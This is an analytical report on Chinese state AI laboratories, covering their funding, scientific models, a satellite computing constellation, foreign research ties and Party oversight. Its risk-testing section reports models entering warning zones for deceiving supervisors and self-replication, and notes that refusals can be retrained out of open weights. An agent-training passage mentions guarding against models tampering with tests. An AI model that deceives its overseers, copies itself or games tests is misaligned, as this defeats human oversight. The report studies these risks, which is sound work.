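The province earmarked 10 billion yuan for building the laboratory, according to a recruitment notice from 之江实验室 (Zhejiang Lab). A study by Strategy Risks, an American business-intelligence firm, found that the province provided $1.25 billion between 2021 and 2023, according to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025). The Human Rights Foundation's press release for the study, *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), gives the sum as a minimum, without dates.

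At the exchange rates of those years, $1.25 billion was about 8.4 billion yuan, or 2.8 billion a year. This may be part of the 10 billion, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice. The amount is large but plausible for a laboratory that was building a campus and buying computers. If Zhejiang Lab had still received money at that rate in 2025, it would have taken about half of the 5.52 billion yuan the province budgeted for all its major research platforms.

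The province also pays for individual projects. A mathematician who worked at the laboratory from 2022 to March 2026 and then moved to Beihang University lists a project on a "science foundation model and data hub", which the provincial science department supported from July 2024 to June 2025. The title matches the work of two of the four headquarters, so the grant probably went towards the laboratory's main scientific model.

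No comparable figure exists for Alibaba or the university. Regardless of how ownership is divided, the province appears to pay for nearly everything, and in 2025 it announced that it would assess its research platforms and drop weak ones. A director who fell out with the provincial government would have no obvious alternative source of funding.

### Models for astronomers, geneticists and geologists

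The laboratory's largest scientific model, 021, has 236 billion parameters. According to 江, the laboratory trained it from scratch to combine knowledge from different sciences, reason across them and handle several kinds of data. The data hub that supplies such models holds more than 60 petabytes (60 million gigabytes) of open data in over 2,000 scientific datasets. 江 gives no test results for 021, and its parameter count does not show whether it can do science.

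Shi Junhui, who helps run the laboratory's earth and space research, explained the reasoning behind such models to 蒋 and colleagues (2026), in *三体计算星座*. Language models learn mostly from what people have written about nature. Shi wants to train models directly on measurements so that they can find regularities nobody has described yet, and argues that today's leading language models are still far from reliable on specialised scientific problems. Shi has a stake in this approach, and the argument needs to be tested by comparing 021 with a good general model on the same tasks.

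The laboratory developed two smaller models with partners through seed classes. It made OneAstronomy with China's National Astronomical Observatories, and Genos with the research arm of the genetics company BGI. Genos is a model of the human genome with around ten billion parameters, and 江 describes it as the first of that size in the world. A genome model learns patterns in DNA sequences and can help predict what a mutation does. The US put BGI's research arm on the Entity List in March 2023, saying that its genetic work contributed to Chinese government surveillance. As with PanGu-alpha, each partner may have its own copy of the weights.

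GeoGPT, a model for the earth sciences, has the most users abroad. The laboratory built it with Chinese and foreign geologists and released it as open source at the European Geosciences Union's annual meeting in April 2025. Some of the published versions start from Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, model families whose weights anyone can download. So Alibaba does contribute something to the laboratory's science, although others can use Qwen too. In July 2026, UNESCO accepted GeoGPT into its international decade of science programme.

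徐 and 黄 (2026), in *活力中国调研行丨探访之江实验室*, reported 56,000 users in July 2026, describing them as researchers in 145 countries. By November the laboratory's figure was above 60,000, still in 145 countries. Neither account defines "user", so the totals may include someone who tried the website once and may omit a university running a downloaded copy.

The laboratory can see what geologists ask the online version of GeoGPT, but not what they ask a downloaded copy. A mining company's questions could show where it hopes to find ore, even if questions about a subject like plate tectonics may seem harmless.

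The laboratory trains on a cluster of 10,000 AI chips, which its engineers built in 203 days as part of a provincial computing centre. 江 does not identify the chips or their owner, so it is unclear how fast the cluster is or whether the laboratory needs the province's consent to use it. Peng Cheng's right to use the Cloud Brain is clearer because the Cloud Brain is its own project.

### The Three-Body Computing Constellation

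The laboratory's most unusual project is the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a group of satellites with onboard computers that can analyse pictures in orbit. It is named after the physics problem of how three bodies move under one another's gravity. A conventional observation satellite sends its pictures down when it passes over a ground station. There are too few stations and too little radio capacity, so less than a tenth of the useful data reaches the ground, according to 戴 (2026), in *活力中国调研行｜把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转*. The constellation's satellites pass data among themselves and send down only the results.

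Clouds are the simplest example. A model on board a satellite can detect cloud over a field, cancel the task and plan another attempt. An ordinary satellite photographs the field anyway, sends down the useless image and has to wait for a new order.

The laboratory announced the satellite project in November 2024, and a rocket put the first 12 satellites into orbit on 14 May 2025, 287 days after the laboratory approved the mission. The fastest of them can perform 744 trillion operations a second. The plan is for 1,000 satellites by about 2032, enough for one to pass over any point on Earth every three minutes. Together they would perform a million trillion operations a second. The project had 20 AI models in orbit by July 2026 and 28, on 17 satellites, by November.

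The satellites' computers are small by AI standards. If all of the first 12 satellites matched the fastest, together they would perform about 9,000 trillion operations a second, roughly as many as a dozen of the Huawei chips in Peng Cheng's new machine. The finished constellation would have only a tenth of the speed that Peng Cheng has already put into trial operation, though the two ratings may use different numerical precision. So the satellites can run modest models but could not train a large one. The partners launched 17 satellites in the first year and a half, and would have to launch more than 160 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2032.

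Tests so far have been practical and fairly small. In November 2025 a model detected a fire in north-western China during a routine pass, classified it as probable straw burning and marked the extent of the smoke. In February 2026 three satellites jointly identified bodies of water partly covered by ice. Two satellites carry X-ray detectors for astronomy, and an onboard model classifies whether a signal is a gamma-ray burst, a brief flash from a distant explosion. This cuts the data sent to Earth from several hundred megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes. The laboratory claims 99 percent accuracy, but for such rare events the numbers of missed bursts and false alarms also matter.

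Much of this reporting comes from a single organised press tour in late July 2026, so the newspapers' matching figures are not independent confirmation.

#### Who controls a model in orbit

The laboratory's stated policy is to neither build nor own satellites. Wang told 戴 that the project could not have started without partners. Twenty-six companies, including the satellite firm ADA Space (国星宇航), took part in the first launch. A satellite launched on 24 July 2026 came from two computing companies, a university in Hangzhou and a space firm. One of the computing companies, the Chinese chip designer MetaX (沐曦), supplied the satellite's graphics processor. The accounts list who built these satellites but not who legally owns each one, so ownership can be attributed only to the partners in general.

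The laboratory runs the control centre and has its own software on board, which makes ownership of the satellite less important. 汪 (2026), in *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网*, reports that a model from the laboratory manages the July satellite's tasks, data processing and commands. It monitors the satellite's condition and can plan work for several satellites together. It is the only model in the laboratory's collection that takes actions as well as answering questions. Those actions are limited to what a satellite can do, and the engineers who set the limits are the model's real custodians.

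The second satellite launched that day carries three weather models from other institutions, two from Fudan University and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science and one from a company in Hangzhou. The developers presumably keep the originals on the ground, but they need the constellation's engineers to test a model in simulation, install it and retrieve the results. The laboratory can therefore refuse to put a model in orbit even when it owns neither the model nor the satellite. Under its "Olive Leaf" plan, it has invited foreign institutions and developers to apply to place models in orbit. Wang describes the constellation as a public good for science.

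The same equipment would be useful to an army, which also needs to find things on the ground quickly and avoid sending large files over vulnerable radio links. 汪 lists "security situational awareness" first among the uses of the weather forecasts, ahead of emergency management, shipping and aviation. The Chinese phrase can mean public safety as well as defence, and forecasts have long been used for both. The possible military uses are a reason to ask who the customers are, but nobody has published a list.

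### "Shared Labs, Shared Harm"

Most of the public accusations against Zhejiang Lab come from "Shared Labs, Shared Harm", a study that Strategy Risks published on 8 December 2025 with funding from the Human Rights Foundation, a New York group that campaigns against authoritarian governments. The study examines one other laboratory, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI), which Shanghai Jiao Tong University founded in 2018. SAIRI is separate from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

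The researchers counted about 11,000 papers from the two laboratories between 2020 and August 2025, of which about 3,000 had co-authors abroad. They also examined the foreign agencies credited with funding the papers, the topics of some of the papers, and the Chinese companies and security bodies that worked with the laboratories. The press coverage does not give Zhejiang Lab's share of the 3,000.

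The allegations also vary in strength. Much of the case concerns the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state defence company that built a police data system used in the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. SAIRI has a substantial link to CETC because its director since 2020, Lu Jun, is a senior CETC scientist. NTD reports that CETC is also a partner of Zhejiang Lab, but describes no joint project. NTD is a campaigning outlet strongly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party, and its article wrongly calls the Xinjiang system the backbone of China's "social credit" scheme. In a press release, the Human Rights Foundation adds that Zhejiang Lab has partnerships with six institutes of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). That would be the most serious allegation against the laboratory, but the release does not name the institutes.

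CAMERA 2.0, a University of Bath programme with $13 million of British public money, listed Zhejiang Lab as an international partner. Strategy Risks emphasises the programme's work on gait recognition, which can identify people by their walk when their faces are hidden. The Bath centre also studies human motion for film, sport and medicine. A 2024 paper by researchers at Zhejiang Lab and Carnegie Mellon University, on tracking many moving objects in video, acknowledged funding from the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. The release connects that work with the monitoring of protests.

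The study sometimes draws broad conclusions from a technique. The release describes AlphaTracker, from the SAIRI half of the study, as capable of "continuous monitoring of individuals in crowded or obscured settings". Tracking software can do that, but according to NTD, AlphaTracker is a tool for studying animal behaviour.

The universities did not answer enquiries from The Epoch Times, according to NTD. Fox News asked MIT, Harvard and Princeton for comment but printed no reply. None of the coverage includes a response from Zhejiang Lab or indicates that a reporter asked for one.

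### What a shared paper can prove

According to Fox News, Strategy Risks objects that Western universities treat these laboratories as ordinary partners although Chinese law obliges every organisation to help the security services. If so, anything a laboratory learns may reach the police or the army. Strategy Risks does not accuse the foreign scientists of spying.

The legal point is a strong one about custody, because a laboratory that cannot lawfully refuse the security services cannot promise foreign partners that its models will stay civilian. But it applies to every university and company in China, so it gives no particular reason to suspect Zhejiang Lab. It also doesn't show that the state has made such a demand.

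Co-authorship is weaker evidence of military use, because the PLA can read a published paper whoever wrote it. The better argument for caution is that collaborators can also share what the paper leaves out, such as unpublished code, data and knowledge of what failed. Showing military use would still require tracing a method from the paper to a project with a military customer.

Paper counts are also hard to interpret for this laboratory because many people can use its name. A Zhejiang University professor may spend only a month a year there. The laboratory also gives outsiders, in China and abroad, grants of up to 500,000 yuan for one or two years. *之江实验室开放课题管理办法（修订）* (2022), which sets the rules for these grants, lists increasing the laboratory's influence in a field as one purpose. Some of the joint papers may therefore reflect a small grant or a part-time post. The count could also miss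 the most sensitive work, since scientists do not publish secret projects.

Staff lists and official purposes are better evidence of a connection. The recruitment notice for 2020 lists national security first among the areas the laboratory supports, ahead of the digital economy and social governance. The chief scientists it names include Wu Jiangxing, a communications engineer who made his career at the PLA's Information Engineering University, and Fang Jiancheng, a navigation specialist from Beihang University, which has close ties to the defence industry. This stated purpose and these appointments make it hard to describe Zhejiang Lab as purely civilian in 2020. Neither the notice nor the study connects GeoGPT, 021 or any other model to a military user.

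## Shanghai AI Laboratory: open scientific models and a published risk framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory builds scientific and general AI models and publishes their weights. It also tests Chinese and foreign models for dangerous abilities, and has proposed thresholds at which developers should add safeguards or stop. These two activities are in tension because the laboratory gives up custody of a model when it publishes the weights, even if later tests find dangerous abilities.

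Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled the laboratory on 11 July 2020, as the city's annual AI conference closed. *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020) reported that companies signed investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan at the same ceremony. In 2023 the state chose the laboratory, which makes large language models itself, to lead work on national standards for them.

### Rank, money and leadership

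The laboratory's rank is less certain than Peng Cheng's. China University Jobs' *About Shanghai AI Laboratory* describes it as a "national-level new-type research institute". Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, used a similar phrase when the Chinese University of Hong Kong announced a joint project with it. Neither phrase is the formal title "national laboratory". LabIndex's *PJLab*, an entry in an anonymous online directory, uses that title and gives the official name as Pujiang Laboratory (浦江实验室), which fits the letters "pjlab" in the laboratory's e-mail addresses. The laboratory may be one of the three national laboratories that the city's science commission counts in Shanghai.

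LabIndex lists the Shanghai city government as the laboratory's founder, with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and the facial-recognition company SenseTime as partners. It estimates the laboratory's budget at 5 to 8 billion yuan a year but gives no source. Even the lower figure would nearly equal the 5.31 billion yuan that Shenzhen's science bureau has set aside for all its laboratories and related platforms in 2026, so the estimate needs better evidence. The laboratory does not appear to publish its budget.

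Tang co-founded SenseTime. Zhou Bowen succeeded him after his death, taking over in April 2024 according to Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, or in July 2024 according to MERICS's *Profile* of the laboratory. Zhou spent 14 years at IBM, ran AI and cloud computing at the online retailer JD.com, and founded a start-up, Frontis.ai, in 2021. In August 2026, TsinghuaC3I's *Bowen Zhou*, a page from his university research group, still listed him as the laboratory's director and chief scientist and as the founder of Frontis.ai.

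He also leads the team that makes the scientific models, according to Tsinghua University's *Intern-S Series* (2025). The person best placed to withhold a model is therefore also responsible for building it. His start-up, Frontis.ai, is less of a concern than it would be if the laboratory kept its weights private, because competitors can download the same models.

### How Intern-S1 handles molecules and signals

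*Intern-S1* (2025) describes the first model in the scientific series, which has 241 billion parameters. The team built it by joining Qwen3, a language model of 235 billion parameters whose weights Alibaba had published, to their own image model of six billion. Qwen3 is a "mixture of experts", meaning that it contains many small networks and a router that picks a few of them for each piece of text. Intern-S1 therefore uses only 28 billion parameters at a time and needs much less computation to run than its size suggests.

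The team then trained the model on another five trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), more than half of them from scientific material. Only about 2 percent of the web text they started with concerned the six fields they wanted: mathematics, physics, chemistry, and the life, earth and materials sciences. To find it, the team had a large language model label a sample, then trained small models on those labels to sort the rest. About half of the text they kept concerned the six fields. Scientific papers supplied more text. The team used a fast program to convert most pages, and a model that was 20 times slower but handled symbols better for pages full of equations.

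Chemists often write a molecule as a line of characters in a notation called SMILES. Cyclopentane, a ring of five carbon atoms, is C1CCCC1. An ordinary language model splits this string into tokens by the same rules it uses for English. It also gives the letter C the same initial representation whether it stands for carbon, a DNA base or the third answer in a multiple-choice test. Intern-S1 first separates the molecules and proteins in a question from the surrounding words, using chemistry software or tags from the user. It then splits each part by rules suited to it and gives each kind of token its own representations. One token covers up to 70 percent more characters of a molecule than in the rival models the team measured, so Intern-S1 can process chemistry with less computing.

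Measurements over time, such as earthquake recordings, brain waves or the brightness of a star, are even harder to represent as text. A separate encoder takes in the raw numbers, shortens long series and passes the result to the language model. The encoder accepts data recorded anywhere from once a day to billions of times a second.

The last stage of Intern-S1's training covered more than 1,000 kinds of task, with software and other models grading its answers. Intern-S1 scored 77.3 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.1 percent for Qwen3 and 87.5 percent for Grok-4, the best closed model in the comparison.

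### The successors

Intern-S1-Pro followed on 4 February 2026. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) repeated the laboratory's description of it as the largest open scientific model in the world. The model has a trillion parameters and 512 experts, eight of which are active at a time. According to *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the team built it by increasing the number of experts in Intern-S1 and giving every group of new experts copies of those Intern-S1 had used most. They trained it on six trillion tokens of text and images. The new material included about 270 billion tokens of detailed descriptions of scientific figures, written by other AI models because captions in papers seldom describe what a figure shows.

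The team argues that a large general model can beat a specialised one in its own field. They compared Intern-S1-Pro with a biology model trained on the same underlying data, using 21 tasks such as predicting whether a protein will dissolve. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.5 to the biology model's 39.2 and scored higher on 17 of the tasks. But the team had also improved the data for Intern-S1-Pro, so size may explain only part of the gain.

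The next model, Intern-S2-Preview, was much smaller, with 35 billion parameters. It came out on 15 May 2026, according to BestHub's *Open‑Source 35B Intern‑S2‑Preview Rivals Trillion‑Parameter Models on Scientific Benchmarks*, and continues from a later Alibaba model, Qwen3.5. The laboratory's model card on the sharing site Hugging Face, InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, reports results comparable to Intern-S1-Pro's on several core scientific tasks. The smaller size is important for a custodian because many people can't run very large models. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory and a rack of expensive chips, while a 35-billion-parameter model needs 35 gigabytes and fits on one chip.

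The newest model, the larger Intern-S2 from August 2026, has 397 billion parameters. It probably descends from one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which has the same number. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes adding images of whole scientific pages, which preserve the layout of figures and tables, to the extracted text used for training. The model's signal encoder now takes up to 300,000 readings, covers radar, and has a companion module that forecasts how a series will continue.

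The team also trained this model to act as an agent. It practised editing files, running programs and repairing software in isolated computing environments, and earned credit only when automatic tests passed. The team hid the answers and restored the original tests before marking, so that the model could not raise its score by tampering with them. Such a system is quite different from Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, which would have no goals and only answer questions.

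For fields where the main model is weak, the team tried an add-on called a Memory Decoder, a small model that has learned from specialist material. Both models read the same text, and each gives a probability for every possible next token. A router then chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

p(final) = (1 − λ) × p(main model) + λ × p(memory)

λ rises when the add-on is better at the subject. The main model's weights stay the same. In biology, an add-on with four billion parameters raised the average score from 56.9 to 60.3. Anyone with the main model's weights could train a similar add-on using whatever material they chose.

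### How good the newest model is

The laboratory compared the 397-billion-parameter model with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, among others. The table gives the best score from those three closed models.

| Test | Task | Intern-S2-Preview | Best of the three closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP20 | Predict a crystal's structure from its composition | 67.9 | 16.8 (Gemini) |
| Biology-Instructions | Predict properties of DNA, RNA and proteins | 56.9 | 13.9 (Gemini) |
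| Mol-Instructions | Answer questions about molecules and proteins | 52.4 | 40.5 (GPT) |
| ProteinBinder-9 | Design proteins that attach to a given target | 4.4 | 2.4 (Claude) |
| SciReasoner | Reason across many sciences | 64.0 | 61.2 (GPT) |
| TOMG-Bench | Design or edit molecules on request | 65.7 | 69.9 (GPT) |
| SciCode | Write code for research problems | 49.1 | 56.2 (Claude) |
| MolecularIQ | Reason about the structure of molecules | 61.5 | 76.4 (GPT) |
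| ResearchClawBench | Carry out a research project from raw data | 18.4 | 21.7 (Claude) |

The model is far ahead on narrow prediction tasks and somewhat behind on coding and whole research projects. Its biggest leads probably exaggerate its advantage. The laboratory had already trained Intern-S1-Pro on the dataset behind Biology-Instructions and would have had little reason to leave it out of the next model's training data. General models from other companies may never have been trained on such questions, so part of the gap probably reflects familiarity with the test.

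The SciReasoner scores are a reason to be cautious about the comparisons in general. In the Intern-S1-Pro report, that model scored 55.5, against 14.7 for Gemini 3 Pro and 13.6 for GPT-5.2. Five months later, the next versions of the two American models scored 60.4 and 61.2, and Chinese rivals from Alibaba and Moonshot made similar jumps. The laboratory probably changed how it put the questions or marked the answers, since four companies are unlikely to have each more than tripled the same skill in five months. If so, the large lead it announced in March was partly an artefact.

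### Yellow lines and red lines

The laboratory wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. Behind it is what the laboratory calls the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety and capability should rise together, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph. A long companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applies the framework to seven areas of risk:

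- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception of the people who test or supervise a model
- AI research that escapes human control
- self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines
- collusion between several AI agents

For each area, the framework covers where people use a model, who or what might cause harm through it, and which abilities the harm would require. It then sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark an intolerable outcome. Developers may deploy a model that is in the green zone, below the yellow line, as long as they keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, they should strengthen the safeguards and control who gets the model. If it crosses the red line, they should suspend its development, deployment or both.

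The testers examined 18 models, none of them the laboratory's own. Thirteen were open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, and five were closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Testing ended on 10 July 2025, shortly before Intern-S1 came out, but the laboratory could have included its existing open model, InternVL3.

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or AI research. No model could complete an attack that required breaking into one machine and using it to reach another. A few reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, entered the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. In that unusually large test, 8,913 volunteers rated their agreement with a statement before and after talking to a model. Claude Sonnet 4 shifted their ratings in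 the intended direction in 63 percent of conversations, and the least persuasive model, one of Alibaba's, did so in 41 percent.

### The biological and chemical tests

The laboratory used written tests to measure models' practical laboratory skill, their hazardous knowledge, and whether they refuse dangerous requests. These tests were a cheaper substitute for the ideal one, which would measure whether a model helps people do dangerous work that they could not do otherwise.

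One test of practical skill asks a model to find a mistake deliberately added to a laboratory procedure. Human experts found 38.4 percent of the mistakes, while OpenAI's o4-mini found 45.1 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 found 44.6 percent. In a second test on fixing failed experiments, DeepSeek's R1 scored within about two points of the experts' 79 percent.

The test of hazardous knowledge was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to weapons, with the most sensitive material removed. Every model beat the human experts in biology and chemistry. The best model score was 87.7 percent in biology, compared with 60.5 for the experts, and 79.4 percent in chemistry, compared with 43.3. These gaps are less alarming than they look because each human figure comes from only two experts, who had to work without reference material.

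Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, refused 95.6 percent of one set of dangerous biological requests, while DeepSeek-V3 refused 12.8 percent. One Alibaba model refused 1.3 percent of a set of chemistry questions that the testers considered explicitly harmful.

The report combines such results into safety scores, where a higher number is safer, and draws its yellow lines on them. The score for hazardous biology is the average of four figures: the share of wrong answers on WMDP, the share of wrong answers on a test about toxic proteins, and the shares of dangerous requests refused in two separate sets. The line corresponds to a model that equals the experts on WMDP, gets 80 percent right on toxic proteins and refuses 80 percent of the requests in each set:

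(39.5 + 20 + 80 + 80) ÷ 4 ≈ 55 percent

By the report's own figures, only Claude Sonnet 4 and the smallest Llama model scored above 55. Most models also scored below the equivalent chemistry threshold of 51.3. The threshold for practical skill is 41.3, the average error rate of human experts. No model had an error rate that low, but o4-mini came close, at about 45.

The testers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, but they wanted a more detailed study of the threats before drawing a firmer conclusion. Their caution seems right, since the tests could understate or overstate the risk. Determined attackers would prompt a model more cleverly than the testers did, but earlier studies found that models with good WMDP scores gave people no significant help beyond what they could find on the internet.

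The most awkward gap is that the laboratory did not test "generalized biological foundation models", which combine many biological skills in one system, because no standard tests for them existed. The report lists them among the abilities that could give an attacker a different order of help. The laboratory took a step towards such a system that same summer when it published Intern-S1, which reads protein sequences and molecules and discusses them in plain language.

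The next version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), dated 15 February, updates five of the seven areas and proposes safeguards for them. The five do not include biology or chemistry, so the gap remained. By then, Intern-S1-Pro, with its much wider training in both subjects, had been available for download for 11 days.

### What the laboratory gives up when it publishes

According to its model card, the smaller Intern-S2-Preview is available both through an online service that requires registration and as downloadable weights, so anyone the laboratory turned away from the service could still download the model. People downloaded the weights 6,982 times in one recent month.

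Someone who downloads a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing, usually for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. This undermines the laboratory's safety score for hazardous biology, because half of the score comes from two refusal figures. If both drop to zero, the score cannot exceed 50 percent, even for a model that gets every question about hazards wrong. The smallest Llama, the safest model in the test, would fall from about 64 percent to 20 percent. By the laboratory's formula, every open model is in the yellow zone once someone has removed its refusals. The framework calls for controlled deployment in that zone, which is impossible once the weights are public.

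The formula is crude, because a model that knows nothing dangerous should count as safe whether or not it refuses. The laboratory calls its lines preliminary. But a better formula for open models would have to rely much more on what a model can do, and by that measure the laboratory's scientific models would probably look worse than most.

There are still good reasons to publish models openly. Outsiders can examine an open model closely. The laboratory relied on this in its own risk tests, where 13 of the 18 models were open, and foreign scientists can check its claims about Intern-S2 in the same way. A hospital can run the model on patient records without sending them to Shanghai. A research group can adapt it to a rare kind of data or repeat an old experiment with exactly the same version, and can keep using it even if Beijing later changes its policy. GeoGPT gives geologists similar freedom.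 The laboratory has also benefited from openness as a developer, because the Intern-S series began with weights that Alibaba released for free.

Publishing its models and risk tests also improves the laboratory's reputation and gives it a better claim to be heard abroad. A foreign scientist who would hesitate to send data to a Chinese state laboratory may be willing to run its model locally. MERICS regards the laboratory as an important participant in AI safety at a time when China's official role is unsettled. China was absent when government safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union first met as a network in November 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers with published safety policies, none of them Chinese.

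The argument against publishing a model is that it can become more dangerous after release. When someone discovers a new way to misuse a closed model, its developer can put it behind a stronger filter. The developer can't do that for copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, and those people can learn better prompts, attach add-ons and buy faster chips. A model that looked harmless in every test before release might cause harm years later.

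How much this matters depends on what an open model adds to tools that people already have. Publishers of open models often argue that anyone can get the same help elsewhere. That is usually fair for a general chatbot, but it is harder for Shanghai AI Laboratory to argue because it advertises its models as better than any rival at specialised biology. In protein design, for example, every model rarely succeeded, but Intern-S2 succeeded nearly twice as often as the best closed model. The present models probably add little danger, because biologists already have powerful open programs for designing proteins, and making anything from a design still takes skill, materials and a laboratory. However, Shanghai AI Laboratory has not published the tests that would show this, and it is much better placed than outsiders to run them before a release.

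There is no public record of the laboratory withholding an Intern model on safety grounds, and Tsinghua describes S1, S1-Pro and S2 as open-source. The Intern-S1 team included safety examples in the later stages of training, and the Intern-S2 team removed unsafe tasks when it built exercises for agents. But the filters they describe for scientific text and images select for relevance and quality, with no step for removing hazardous biology or chemistry. The Intern-S1 team filtered life-science texts more strictly than texts on materials, but only because there were so many more of them. The 25 benchmarks that *Intern-S2-Preview* lists for the largest model all measure ability, and the smaller model's card reports no safety tests.

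Concordia AI has since addressed open models directly in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It published the framework in November 2026 with the Chinese company Z.AI, which also releases open models. None of the listed contributors is from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

As a compromise, the laboratory could use its own Memory Decoder, an add-on that is separate from the main model. It could publish the main weights and keep a decoder specialised in a hazardous field on its own computers, where it could vet users and record their questions. This would protect only the knowledge in the add-on, and others could try to train a substitute, but the laboratory would remain the custodian of the most sensitive part without closing the rest.

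## How Party and military priorities reach a laboratory

The head of a Chinese state laboratory answers to both the government, which founded and pays for the laboratory, and the Communist Party, whose committees sit alongside the government at every level and outrank it. Party leaders could send a laboratory a direct order, but they often do not need to, because they set the goals that funders follow and choose many of the people who run the funding bodies.

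### The commission at the top

The Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023. Its founding text, translated in CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), authorizes it to choose major research projects, bring military and civilian science together, and "coordinate the layout of strategic S&T forces such as national laboratories". "Layout" presumably covers where the laboratories are and what each one works on. The same reform abolished an older Party group that had overseen the building of national laboratories.

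It also put the national committee on science ethics under the commission. The committee used to make decisions for the State Council, China's cabinet, and is now only an expert body. Experts who object to a national project therefore have to take their objections to the people who chose it.

The commission's director, Ding Xuexiang, belongs to the small standing committee at the top of the Party and was once chief of staff to Party leader Xi Jinping. He trained as a materials scientist and worked for years at a research institute in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026) still identified him as director in January 2026. The other members are mostly unknown. Cheung (2025) could confirm only one, the minister of natural resources, in *China’s Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*. The commission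 held three full meetings between its founding and the start of 2024.

The commission meets only every few months and cannot follow individual laboratories, so the science ministry does the daily work as its permanent office. The ministry also remains responsible for building national laboratories. It now reports directly to the Party, according to South China Morning Post's *China names new science ministry chief to help lead hi-tech self-reliance drive*. Before the reform it had 364 posts, or more than 1,000 people including its affiliated bodies. Cheung thinks the ministry can cope with its double role, but a staff that size can hardly read every laboratory's research plans closely.

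Much therefore depends on the provinces. More than ten had set up their own Party science commissions by mid-2024, many of them led jointly by the provincial Party secretary and the governor. The governor or a mayor generally chairs the council of a provincial laboratory, so the same person may pass on Beijing's priorities through the commission and then adopt them for the laboratory through its council.

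National leaders sometimes inspect laboratories in person. Ji (2026), in *Vice-premier stresses basic research during inspections*, reported that Ding visited Beijing's Huairou Laboratory in May 2026 and heard about its progress. Funders learn from such a visit that the laboratory matters, even if the visitor gives no instructions.

### How a plan becomes a research topic

In 2017 the State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Xi discussed AI at study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's leadership group, in October 2018 and April 2025. Ministries turn what he says there into tasks. *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* (Johnson, 2025) reports that the industry ministry's leaders met to do this on 3 June 2025, less than six weeks after the second session. The tasks they listed included more computing power, better industrial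 datasets and common technical standards.

The State Council (2025) released the broadest current plan, "AI+", on 26 August and addressed it to every province and ministry. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. The targets are for more than 70 percent of the market to adopt new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The goal for 2035 is an "intelligent" economy and society.

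The plan's section on science has no numerical targets. It calls for faster development and use of large scientific models, AI upgrades for major research facilities, and open, shared, high-quality datasets. Zhejiang Lab and Shanghai AI Laboratory were already doing much of this. Zhejiang Lab had reorganised around computing for science two years earlier, so its work on scientific models cannot be a response to the plan. But the plan gives provinces a good reason to keep funding such work.

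The plan also affects what laboratories do with their models. The State Council wants a thriving open-source community, and suggests that universities count open-source contributions towards students' credits and professors' recognition. Publishing a model's weights is therefore in line with national policy, and a director who withholds them may have to explain why. The plan also calls for better use of AI in "maintaining and shaping national security", but leaves provinces and ministries to work out what this means for a laboratory.

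Officials then write plans for particular sectors. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which CSET has translated, sets a target of 1,000 model companies. The *2025 Annual List of High Technology Achievement Industrialization Pilot Projects* (2026), from the industry ministry (MIIT), matches each technology with the company, institute or university that has to bring it to market. Most of these organizations are state-controlled, which the translators take as a sign that Beijing is still nervous about giving strategic technology to private firms.

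### Appointments and the Party committee

The Party's Organization Department manages the careers of roughly 3,000 senior officials, according to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026). These officials include leaders of provinces, state-owned companies and universities, the kinds of institution that set up laboratories and sit on their councils. A governor who hopes for promotion has a personal reason to show that the local laboratory serves national goals.

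The powers of a laboratory's Party committee depend on the type of institution. The Party's constitution allows two arrangements for public institutions. In the first, which Chinese public universities use, the Party committee decides major questions and the director carries out its decisions. In the second, the director is in charge and the Party organisation supports the work. New-type R&D institutions such as Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab, which have councils and directors, are closer to the second. The science ministry's 2019 guidance also requires them to have a Party organisation that provides political guidance.

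That guidance does not give the Party secretary an explicit veto over research. The secretary's influence probably comes mostly through personnel, since the Party claims the right to manage officials throughout the state. China Brief's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push* describes several state laboratories' job advertisements that require or prefer Party membership for managerial and human-resources posts. Scientists can often get jobs there without being members, but the people who hire and promote them are more likely to be members.

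The 2019 guidance predates the current debate about open models and has no rule on releasing weights. A Party secretary who opposed a release would probably go to the council's chair, who is usually a senior Party official. A director would be very unlikely to release the weights against the chair's wishes, even if the charter allowed it.

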